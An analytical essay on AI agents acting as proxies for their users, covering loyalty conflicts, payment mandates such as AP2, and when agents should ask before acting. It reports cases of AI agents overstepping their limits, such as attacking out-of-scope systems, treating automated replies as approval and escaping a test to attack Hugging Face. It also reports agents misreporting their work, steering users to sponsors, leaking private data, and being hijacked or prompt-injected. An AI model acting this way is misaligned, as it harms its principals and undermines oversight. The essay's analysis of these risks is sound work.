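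### Asking permission and going ahead anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found worse behaviour when it gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. Some of them attacked software that wasn't part of the challenge. The older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and a pre-release version of Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The tests ran without the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, and no real system was at risk.

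So Astra looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests but more dangerous in AISI's. This may be partly because completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to try, and Astra is more skilled. An agent that scores well on avoiding unwanted purchases may still go beyond its instructions in other work.

Explicit limits in the instructions made the behaviour much less common but didn't eliminate it. In results that AISI supplied for OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly limited the task. The first figure is 12%, well below the 29.2% AISI reported later that month, so the exact rate seems to depend on how AISI ran or counted the test.

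Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Amira could have the same problem if her agent emailed her about a large order and took her out-of-office message as a yes. Human agents face a stricter standard, so Joe had to wait for Bernice's own answer about the drinks.

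AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If it attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the result would be less alarming, but the good results in other tests would also be in doubt. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest.

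### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and had sometimes failed to disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT-6.1 Astra*.

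A more persistent agent is also more likely to exceed its authority. When the supplier's website rejects Amira's password, a lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one tries something else, possibly something she never allowed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI as having to choose between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour. Customers notice laziness at once but may not notice an agent exceeding its authority for months. Commercial pressure therefore gives a company a reason to err towards persistence, though OpenAI didn't do so in this case.

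In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its model for the hardest projects. According to a passage quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is a significant weakness for a principal. If Amira's agent reports that it placed her order but not that it had to switch suppliers, she can't object until the wrong boxes arrive.

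### When an organisation runs the agent

The largest incidents of 2026 are less informative about the risks to individuals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scientific American reported that the agents exploited a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the test, so it was both provider and principal. The incident shows how far agents can exceed their instructions, but there was no separate user who might have been held responsible.

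AISI had its own incident that month, in which the user and the provider were different organisations. AISI says it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

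AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but was still surprised by it. Ten in 122 is a high rate, but few people ask their agents to break into computers. The surprise is more relevant to ordinary users. If specialists who test these models for a living didn't expect the behaviour, it would be harsh to blame Amira for failing to predict something much less dramatic.

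### When someone else misleads the agent

A fraudster may be able to get Amira's agent to do what he wants without having her password. One method, called prompt injection, is to put instructions in an email or on a web page that the agent will read. The agent should treat the text as information, but it may follow the instructions as if Amira had given them. A human bookkeeper might believe a false invoice, but he would rarely mistake a stranger's letter for an order from his boss.

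AI agents have become much harder to fool in this way. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted attacks 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks it had selected from earlier competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a very low failure rate can be worth exploiting, because an attacker can send the same message to many agents at almost no cost. If 0.21% of attempts worked in real life, a message to 10,000 agents would fool about 21 of them. Agents that run on the same model also tend to share its weaknesses, whereas a trick that works on one human bookkeeper may fail on the next, who is more suspicious or happens to know the supplier.

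Other AI agents may also deceive a proxy. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and let them find a message board with posts urging them to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate doesn't show how often it would follow such instructions in normal use. Besides giving away money, a manipulated proxy can make promises that people may expect Amira to keep.

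In the most serious form of the attack, a criminal takes over the agent completely. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI product. Its testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, which let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where she had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers were experts working with OpenAI to find and fix such flaws.

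A victim of such an attack would have trouble proving what had happened. If someone hijacked Amira's agent and used it to insult a customer from her account, the message would appear to come from her. Amira could say that she neither wrote nor authorised it, but the best evidence might be in records that only the provider holds.

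## Whose interests does an AI agent serve?

Suppose Nora asks an AI agent to buy a record player for less than $500. Two shops sell the model she wants, one for $425 and the other for $450. The agent buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that shop. The agent has kept to her budget and no criminal has interfered, so she has little reason to suspect that she overpaid by $25.

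Mark Riedl and Deven Desai describe a case like this in *AI Agents and the Law*. They call it the "agentic loyalty problem", meaning that an AI agent may serve the company that deploys it at the user's expense. Tom would have broken his duty of loyalty by doing the same. Here the software is working as its provider intended, unlike when an agent buys unwanted eggs or deletes a database, so a more capable model might just favor the company more smoothly.

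### Who controls the agent?

When Nora asks Tom to buy a car, his instructions come from her. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that several parties control an AI agent before its user types anything. The trainer sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The host runs the model and sets policies for its use. The developer builds the rest of the agent, including its tools and standing instructions. If Nora uses an AI agent, her request comes last, and she can't see or change what the others have done. They may be three separate companies, and she may have a contract with only one.

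Her request may also rank last. Developers usually put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives with each request and that users normally don't see. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 put the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. This order makes sense because otherwise anyone could switch off a safety rule by asking. But it would also put a developer's "prefer our partner shops" above Nora's "find the cheapest".

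Shared control of an agent becomes a problem for Nora when one of the parties controlling it can gain from her loss, and she usually can't tell whether that is so. If the trainer, the host and the developer all do better when she gets the cheapest record player, it doesn't matter to her that they share control. A rule against helping with fraud limits what the agent will do for her, but it doesn't favour anyone else's business. So Cheong and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that an agent's loyalty can't be undivided when so many parties shape what it does.

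### Software has no greed of its own

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, argues that an AI agent's loyalty is divided because trainers, hosts, providers and users all impose rules on it. Its table of common misconceptions includes the idea that software is more loyal than a person. Software might seem more loyal because Tom may be tempted if Ruth offers him $300 to steer Nora towards her car, while an AI agent has no use for the money and no brother who sells sports cars.

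The idea is partly right, because using an AI agent removes the temptations that depend on the proxy's own wants, and these cause much of the disloyalty among human agents. But Ruth can pay the provider, which does want money. The provider also has more to sell than Tom, whose disloyalty would get Ruth only one buyer. The provider could send her thousands by adding one line to a system prompt.

Ruth may not even need to pay. Cheong and colleagues use the term "third-party capture" for cases in which an agent ends up serving someone it was supposed to deal with on its principal's behalf. People usually do this for money or convenience. An AI agent may do it because it can't reliably tell who is giving it instructions and its training rewards it for being responsive. Cheong and colleagues describe experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which a false display name was enough to get administrator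 access from one agent. Another agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request, but carried it out without doing so.

Researchers can check a model for bias toward a sponsor in a way they can't check Tom, and this advantage could matter a great deal. They can give the model the same shopping request a thousand times, with and without a sponsor, and compare the results.

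### How a provider can profit

The most familiar conflict of interest is paid placement, where a seller pays for its product to appear or to appear first. A provider can also steer users towards its own services. In April 2025, Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products using the shopper's purchase history, preferences and audio data.

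*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in its app, record what they buy from competitors and favour its advertisers. Users don't know how Amazon's agent weighs the company's products against the alternatives. This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer people, but not that it has done so.

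The provider can also profit from the principal's data, even if the agent buys the right thing at the right price. An agent with access to Nora's email, calendar and bank account could work out, without being told, that she is ill or short of money. Her provider might want to use this for advertising or to train other models. Under agency law, a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information is disloyal even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the same principle to cover a company that learns about its competitors from the purchases its shopping agent makes.

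The most valuable fact may be how much Nora is willing to pay, and Tom must not tell Ruth. But if the agent's provider also runs the shop, the seller may already know.

Telling Nora about these conflicts would only partly help. She would need time to read the disclosure and another agent to switch to, and she still wouldn't see the $425 offer that her agent passed over. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think the companies behind consumer agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, at least in fields such as health and finance.

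### Has this happened?

Language models have favoured sponsors in tests. According to a summary by Cheong and colleagues, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by Wu, Liu and others tested 23 models on commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They even promoted payday loans when instructed to in a system prompt. They did this by omitting information and describing the options selectively, rather than by lying explicitly.

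*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the four experiments with twelve models and reports an easy defence. When the user added a request of about 30 tokens (word fragments), the effect disappeared in every model, except for harmful sponsored products. The result is encouraging for someone choosing a flight with a chatbot's help, but less useful when a proxy makes the purchase, because the user may not look at the options before the money is spent.

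Some ads already reach AI agents in ordinary use. Agents often connect to shops and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside tools. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 open MCP connections and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. When queried, 226 servers returned ads. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led.

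On an ordinary website, Nora sees the ad and its label together. When she uses an agent, both go to the model, which may pass on the recommendation without the label. In many cases, the tool's operator inserted the ad, so an agent may rely on sources that take money from sellers even if its provider doesn't. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest attaching a standard label to each ad, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model wrote.

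The paper didn't test whether the ads changed what agents bought, but it cites controlled experiments in which sponsored tags, promotional wording and a product's list position all affected agents' choices. It also cites an audit that found ChatGPT's ads were placed below the answer and separate from it. This placement is much better for users than a recommendation with a hidden sponsor.

So models will steer users when a company tells them to, and ads reach agents, though rarely so far. None of this shows that a company has secretly told its shopping agent to make users pay more. But such a practice would be hard to detect, since each user would lose a small amount and never see the better offer. Exposing it would probably take a leak, a lawsuit or a systematic test.

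### When both sides use AI agents

An AI agent can also fail the person it represents by bargaining badly. The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

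The market worked surprisingly well. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the actual goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which suggests that it had matched his taste without accounting for what he had.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. Participants didn't know this. Those with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

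The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could compare the results from all four markets when they answered, while a real customer sees only one result and would have even less chance of noticing. If she bought 100 similar items a month, the weaker agent could cost her about $245 without any single deal looking unfair.

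People also couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to be tough. Aggressive sellers had asked for higher prices in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions made no significant difference. The trial was small and involved colleagues who had volunteered, so toughness might help more in a market of strangers. Anthropic also sells both models, so it could benefit from the finding that the better one gets better deals.

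Other research supports the general finding. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain for both consumers and merchants, and found large differences in how good a deal each model got for its user. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that larger models negotiated better within Google's Gemini series, but not consistently across all the models tested. When the seller had a monopoly, so the buyer's agent couldn't threaten to go elsewhere, every model got worse results for the buyer.

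Haiku apparently did what it could, so it wasn't disloyal to anyone. A provider, however, would put lower-paying customers in the same position as the employees with Haiku if it gave them less computing power without telling them. Cheong and colleagues count doing so as a form of self-dealing. Nora can decide that a cheap agent is good enough for her only if she knows she has one.

### Too many restaurants

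Shopping agents may also favour some sellers even when nobody has paid or instructed them to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for imaginary customers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and her agent had to find the cheapest place that offered both.

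Each customer's gain was the value of getting what she wanted minus the price she paid. That value was twice the average price of the items, or zero if anything she wanted was missing. Suppose the dish costs $15 on average, so the right meal is worth $30 to her. If her agent finds it for $14, she gains $16. If the agent pays $12 at a restaurant without the live music she wanted, she loses $12.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the researchers gave the agents the three best matches. The leading commercial models did worse when the agents had to search for themselves, but still did better than a strategy of choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dish and checking nothing else.

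When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. This removes one of the main reasons to use software for shopping, its ability to compare 100 restaurants when a person would lose interest after five.

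All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. If newer agents do the same, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. People have similar habits, such as clicking on the first search result, but a seller who learns one popular model's habit can exploit everyone who uses it.

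### Can it keep a secret?

A buyer's agent has to know the buyer's limit and keep it from the seller. In Anthropic's trial, one agent started looking for a bicycle by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend. This did little harm, because every participant had the same budget, and the agent got a bicycle for $65 after the seller had suggested $75. But if Nora's agent told Ruth that it could spend $10,000, Ruth would have little reason to accept $9,000. The agent could avoid this without lying by declining to state its limit, as Tom would.

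Agents have disclosed information much more sensitive than a budget. Cheong and colleagues describe an incident from Shapira and colleagues' experiments in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing information such as bank account details, medical records and Social Security numbers, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. That number is a count of emails, not a failure rate, so it doesn't show how often Nora's agent would reveal her limit to a seller who simply asked. Neither do OpenAI's office tests, in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes sent out private data.

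Filling in forms creates a similar risk, even when nobody is trying to trick the agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an agent that applies for a loan by passing the user's financial records from her bank to a different lender. The lender may need to know Nora's salary, but if the agent attaches three months of bank statements, the lender also learns that she pays a therapist and sends money to her brother. A friend helping with the form would probably realise that she didn't want to share this, but the agent may attach the statements just because the form has a box for attachments.

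An agent may also make things up about its principal. In a long conversation about borrowing a colleague's dog for the day, one agent in Anthropic's trial apologised for a delay and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person online. This invention was harmless, but a similar one on a loan application could be a false statement in Nora's name.

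Nora can't always fix a leak by telling her agent to forget something. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied said it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the text of the current session, where the agent could use them.

### Refusing to break the law

A proxy's loyalty to its user should have limits. *Agents Aren't Agents* compares human and AI agents using the example of Nora, who is selling a house with a crack in the wall and tells her proxy to describe it as well maintained. A human estate agent would probably refuse, for fear of losing his licence and being sued by the buyers. An AI agent has neither fear, so without a built-in rule against helping with fraud, it may just write the description.

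Agency law requires a human agent to follow only lawful instructions, and to tell the principal if he refuses one. In their work on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues argue for similar limits and call software that carries out even illegal orders an "AI henchman". Cheong and colleagues use the term to explain why complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous. They also warn that current safeguards are incomplete and fairly easy to get around.

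This limit protects Nora as well as the buyers. If they discover the crack, they can sue her, and no human agent would share the liability. If she didn't know that leaving it out was illegal, the refusal serves as the warning a good estate agent would have given her.

It protects her even more when she hasn't asked for anything illegal. If she tells her agent to get the best price, the agent might invent a rival bidder to pressure the buyers. The lie would be told in her name, though she never wanted it, and she could lose the sale. An agent that obeys the law both in which instructions it accepts and in how it carries them out removes some of the risk that worried Sweeney.

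Because the law can be unclear, an agent may refuse to do something legal. It should therefore tell Nora that it is refusing and why, so that she can ask a lawyer or do the task herself. Quietly doing something else would be worse, because she might not find out until it was too late to object.

The exception should also be narrow. In another version of the record player example in *AI Agents and the Law*, the agent chooses the more expensive shop because its commitment to ending animal cruelty fits the values the model learned in training. No one has bribed the agent, and Nora might approve of its choice, but buying from the cheaper shop would have been legal, and the money was hers. Riedl and Desai conclude that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where its actions would break the law. On that view, the agent can tell Nora about the shop's policy, but she should decide whether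 it is worth the extra money.

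## Can limits and confirmations keep the risk small?

Nora can limit what her AI agent can do and make it check with her before it acts, even if she can't tell why it chose one shop over another. A spending limit still works if the agent is careless or a fraudster has misled it, as long as something other than the agent enforces the limit. A confirmation works only if the agent asks when it should and Nora thinks before she answers.

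### Instructions that a third party can check

When Nora told her AI agent to spend at most $10,000 on a car, Ruth could not see the limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show it to her. Nora's agent would carry three digital documents, called tokens. An ID token identifies Nora, an agent token identifies the agent and can describe its weaknesses, and a delegation token states what the agent may do for Nora and when her permission ends. Nora signs the delegation token cryptographically, so Ruth's software can check that the signature came from Nora's key and that nobody has altered the text since. The proposal extends OAuth, an existing system that lets people do things like allow a calendar app to read their bookings from an airline.

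Ordinary software can enforce a permission only if it is exact, such as "spend no more than $10,000". It can't enforce "don't spend too much", because that needs interpreting. South and colleagues recommend starting with limits on the files, websites and accounts the agent can reach, because they can be listed. Users could still write their instructions in plain language. In one example, a user allows access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones. A language model turns that instruction into exact rules, and the user corrects and approves them.

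The translation is a weak point because the user may overlook an error in a long set of rules, and an attacker might trick the model into writing permissions that are too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that the choice of permissions may depend on a model. Cryptography can prevent an agent from giving another agent broader permissions than its own, but it can't show that the original permissions were what Nora wanted.

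Europe is developing an official format for such permissions. Rida (2025) writes in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that the EU's digital identity wallet could hold a statement that "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a shop could check online. Rida thinks a purchase above €100 would generally not bind Y, unless Y had made the agent appear to have more authority. But this assumes that courts will apply the rules for human agents to software, and it isn't settled whether they will.

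Even without that assumption, a checkable limit could help Nora, because she can probably cancel a $12,000 deal if Ruth knew about the limit. A token that Ruth's software has to read before dealing would make it hard for Ruth to claim she didn't know.

South and colleagues point to another possible defence under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, where two parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party doesn't follow the procedure and misses an error that it would have caught, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. So if a shop agreed to check Nora's limit and didn't, she might not have to pay.

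### Buying a record player, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the same idea to shopping. It uses the word "mandate" for the signed document that records what the principal has authorised. Suppose Nora wants a particular record player for less than $500 and won't be available when her agent buys it. Under the procedure in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

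1. Nora tells the agent what she wants. It drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which covers the item and the shops it may use, and an open Payment Mandate, which covers her card and the $500 limit.
2. An approval screen shows her both mandates, checks her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs them. The mandates include the agent's own public key, so that another program can't use them.
3. Nora gets on with her day. The agent finds the record player for $450, and the shop sends it a signed description of the order.
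4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. It sends the payment mandates to the company that holds Nora's payment details, which checks the order against her limit and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the order is the one it offered and that it meets Nora's conditions. It then starts the payment, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
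6. The shop and the payment processor send back signed receipts.

If the record player costs $520, the purchase fails at the fourth step. If the shop can't tell whether the order meets one of Nora's conditions, it can return an error that requires her to come back and approve the order herself.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the approval screen and all the checks to run on ordinary code, not on a language model. This is sensible, because an agent that a fraudster has misled can't then talk its way past them. The arrangement can also keep the shop from learning that Nora would have paid $500, which Tom would have had a duty to keep secret. Eco, a vendor, puts the budget in the payment mandate in its list of possible conditions, so the shop doesn't need to see the budget, though its payment processor might.

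AP2 is new, and few people have had a chance to rely on it. In April 2026, Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. An alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for specifications. Google's assistant, Gemini, now makes purchases through AP2 and lets users set a hard spending cap, according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*. Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* that the feature became free in six countries on 17 November.

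Many shops are not ready for AP2. Google plans to combine it with a standard that lets agents browse a shop's products and fill a basket, but only 26 sites had adopted that standard by September (Rijo, *Explaining UCP*, 2026). United Airlines, Delta and Amazon have banned shopping agents (Engadget, *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts*, 2026). A shop that doesn't use such a scheme can't check Nora's conditions, so she would have to rely on a limit on her card or wallet.

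### What the checks can't catch

When a purchase is disputed, people need to know what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within those limits. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, expects signed mandates to show both. Mandates could also stop some frauds. If Amira's mandate lists the accounts her agent may pay, a message claiming that her supplier has a new bank account won't be enough to redirect the money.

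But Nora's $450 record player would pass all the checks even if another shop on her list had it for $425. She could add a rule about getting the lowest price, but then she would need rules about delivery times and shops with terrible reviews. As Sweeney would expect, the agent would eventually face a situation her instructions didn't cover.

A signed mandate can also count against Nora. Suppose she asked for a record player with built-in speakers, but the agent left the speakers out of the mandate and she approved it without noticing. The shop would have good evidence that she agreed to the order. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should turn a request into a mandate, which is the step where this mistake would happen. AP2 also lets a trusted provider sign with its own key instead of the user's. That signature would show only that the provider vouched for Nora's consent, which is weak evidence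 if she is complaining about the provider's software.

A limit of $500 per order also doesn't stop an agent from placing ten orders for $450 each. AP2 forbids an agent to use an open mandate for a second order unless the first has failed, but an agent that ignores Nora's instructions might ignore this rule too. It would be safer for her wallet to keep a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a similar system, Bounded Agents, which tracks what an agent has already done and spent and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

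Much of a proxy's work involves no payment. When Amira's agent promised a supplier that she would pay by Friday, there was no checkout step where anyone could have compared the promise with what she wanted. She could let the agent draft emails but not send them, because once it can send them, it can promise almost anything.

### When is it worth asking?

An AI agent should check with the person it acts for when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose Nora's agent does 200 tasks for her in a month and gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs her $40. If it never asks, she can expect four mistakes and a loss of $160.

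Now suppose the agent asks her to confirm everything. Each question takes $0.50 worth of her attention, for a total of $100. If she misses 30% of the mistakes, she also loses $48. The combined cost is $148, so confirming everything saves her $12.

Nora would do much better if the agent asked only about the riskiest acts. Suppose 20 of the 200 acts, such as orders from unfamiliar shops, account for $120 of the expected loss. That is $6 for each act, so a question is well worth $0.50. The other 180 acts have an expected loss of about $0.22 each, so asking about them would cost more than it could save. If the agent asks only about the 20, Nora spends $10 on questions, loses $36 through mistakes she misses, and loses $40 on the other 180, for a total of $86. This requires the agent to be calibrated well enough that it can tell which 20 acts are risky.

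The result changes if every act also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of costing Nora $20,000, perhaps because a fraudster persuades the agent to send him her savings. This would add $400 a month to her expected loss, two and a half times as much as all the ordinary mistakes. But such a loss would happen only about once every four years, so she could easily use the agent for a year or two and conclude that it was safe.

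The table shows Nora's expected monthly cost, including her attention. It assumes that the disaster is equally likely in every act and that she would miss 30% of disasters too. In the last column, a hard cap limits the loss to $500.

| How often the agent asks | Ordinary mistakes only | With a rare $20,000 loss | With that loss capped at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $160 | $560 | $170 |
| Every time | $148 | $268 | $151 |
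| About the 20 riskiest acts | $86 | $458 | $95 |

Nora should accept 200 questions a month if there is no cap, because most of the danger lies in acts that look routine, but the cap reduces the number she needs to 20. If the agent never asks, the cap saves her $390 a month on average, while halving the number of ordinary mistakes would save only $80. An agent's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe for her to use. These average savings also understate the value of a cap for anyone who can't afford to lose $20,000 even once.

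A spending cap is less convenient because Nora would have to approve larger purchases separately. It also doesn't limit the harm if the agent sends her medical records to the wrong person. She can limit that risk by not giving the agent access to the records.

### Do AI agents ask when they should?

There is little direct evidence on this. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the agent stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it, so it does recognise some gaps. But an agent could ask about the colour of a button and then delete a database without asking. The comparison doesn't show how many gaps the agent missed or how many of its questions were worth asking.

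Telling an agent when to ask seems to help, since rules about approval made unauthorised transactions less common in OpenAI's office tests.

Google says it designed Gemini to ask about ambiguous instructions and to get confirmation or advance approval before clicking "Buy". When one of its executives wanted a USB-C charger, Gemini asked him about the wattage and colour. Such questions are useful, but these missing details are easy to notice because the shop lists chargers in different colours. A ballot paper, however, would give an agent no reason to ask about Sweeney's fraudulent candidate.

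The agent must also wait for its principal to answer. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. When an agent does this, asking for confirmation doesn't protect the principal, even if the agent asks at the right moment.

### How carefully do people check?

My example generously assumed that Nora would catch 70% of mistakes, but real users may catch far fewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

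The results of a test with dangerous commands are more worrying. According to Hyrax, a vendor that reported Anthropic's results on its blog, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If Nora were no better than these testers, confirming everything would cost her $238 a month, compared with $160 for never checking. Confirming only the 20 riskiest acts would cost $154, just $6 less than never checking.

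She would probably do better than that, since a record player that is too expensive is easier to spot than a dangerous line of code. People may also pay more attention to questions about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some presumably just preferred a different plan, but they must at least have read the one they rejected. So it might be better for an agent to show Nora its plan for a whole trip than to ask her about each booking.

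Anthropic's solution is to have an automated classifier review the commands instead. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 89%, and in August 2026 Anthropic made this kind of review the default for many customers. Anthropic benefits when Claude can work longer without interruption, so an independent test would be welcome. A classifier might stop an agent from deleting Nora's files, because almost anyone would object to that, but it is less suited to catching acts that only she would object to because of a personal dislike, such as hers of pink boxes.

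Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%, according to an unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's own account of the study, reports that experienced users also interrupt more often. Their interruption rate is about 9%, compared with 5% for beginners, according to the unofficial summary. They seem to be replacing approval with supervision, which may work well for a programmer who is watching the screen but works poorly for someone who uses a proxy because she is busy elsewhere.

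### When the agent feels like part of you

People might also be slow to overrule an AI agent because its choices feel like their own. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, predicts this, but researchers have yet to test the hypothesis.

In the paper's example, an investor's AI agent has learned from three years of her trades. Its decisions look like ones she would have made, so she approves them all. When it starts to exploit less-informed traders, she may see the trades without recognising that she should stop them. In that case, she has failed to notice the harm rather than made excuses for it.

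This seems plausible, since many people find it harder to spot mistakes in their own writing than in someone else's. But a simpler explanation is that an agent that has been right for three years has earned some trust, whether or not it feels like part of its user. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give people equally accurate agents, only some of which imitate their users, and measure how long each group takes to stop a harmful change.

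If the hypothesis is right, an agent that got better at predicting what Nora wants would make fewer mistakes, but she would catch a smaller share of them. That would be another reason to prefer limits that work when she isn't paying attention.

The paper also cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which people were more willing to use a machine to get a dishonest result when they could give it a general goal. An exact mandate might discourage this, because it is harder to ask for something dishonest when you have to spell it out and sign it.

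### Is a proxy that stops and asks still useful?

Sweeney objects that a proxy which stops at every gap would rarely be useful. An agent that asks only some of the time partly avoids this problem. Nora's agent asks about 20 acts but still helps a lot by doing the other 180 by itself.

A delay can help even if the agent doesn't notice a problem. For example, Amira's agent could hold every message to a supplier for an hour and show her the list. She could then delete a promise the agent had seen no reason to question. Most suppliers wouldn't mind the wait, though an agent bidding in an auction couldn't wait that long.

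An agent has less need to ask before doing something that can be undone. If Nora can return a wrong $40 purchase and lose only $4, a 2% chance of a mistake is an expected loss of $0.08, so a $0.50 question isn't worth asking. The ability to undo a mistake can also be worth paying for. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong dates for a $400 hotel room, the expected loss is $20, so a refundable room would be worth an extra $10.

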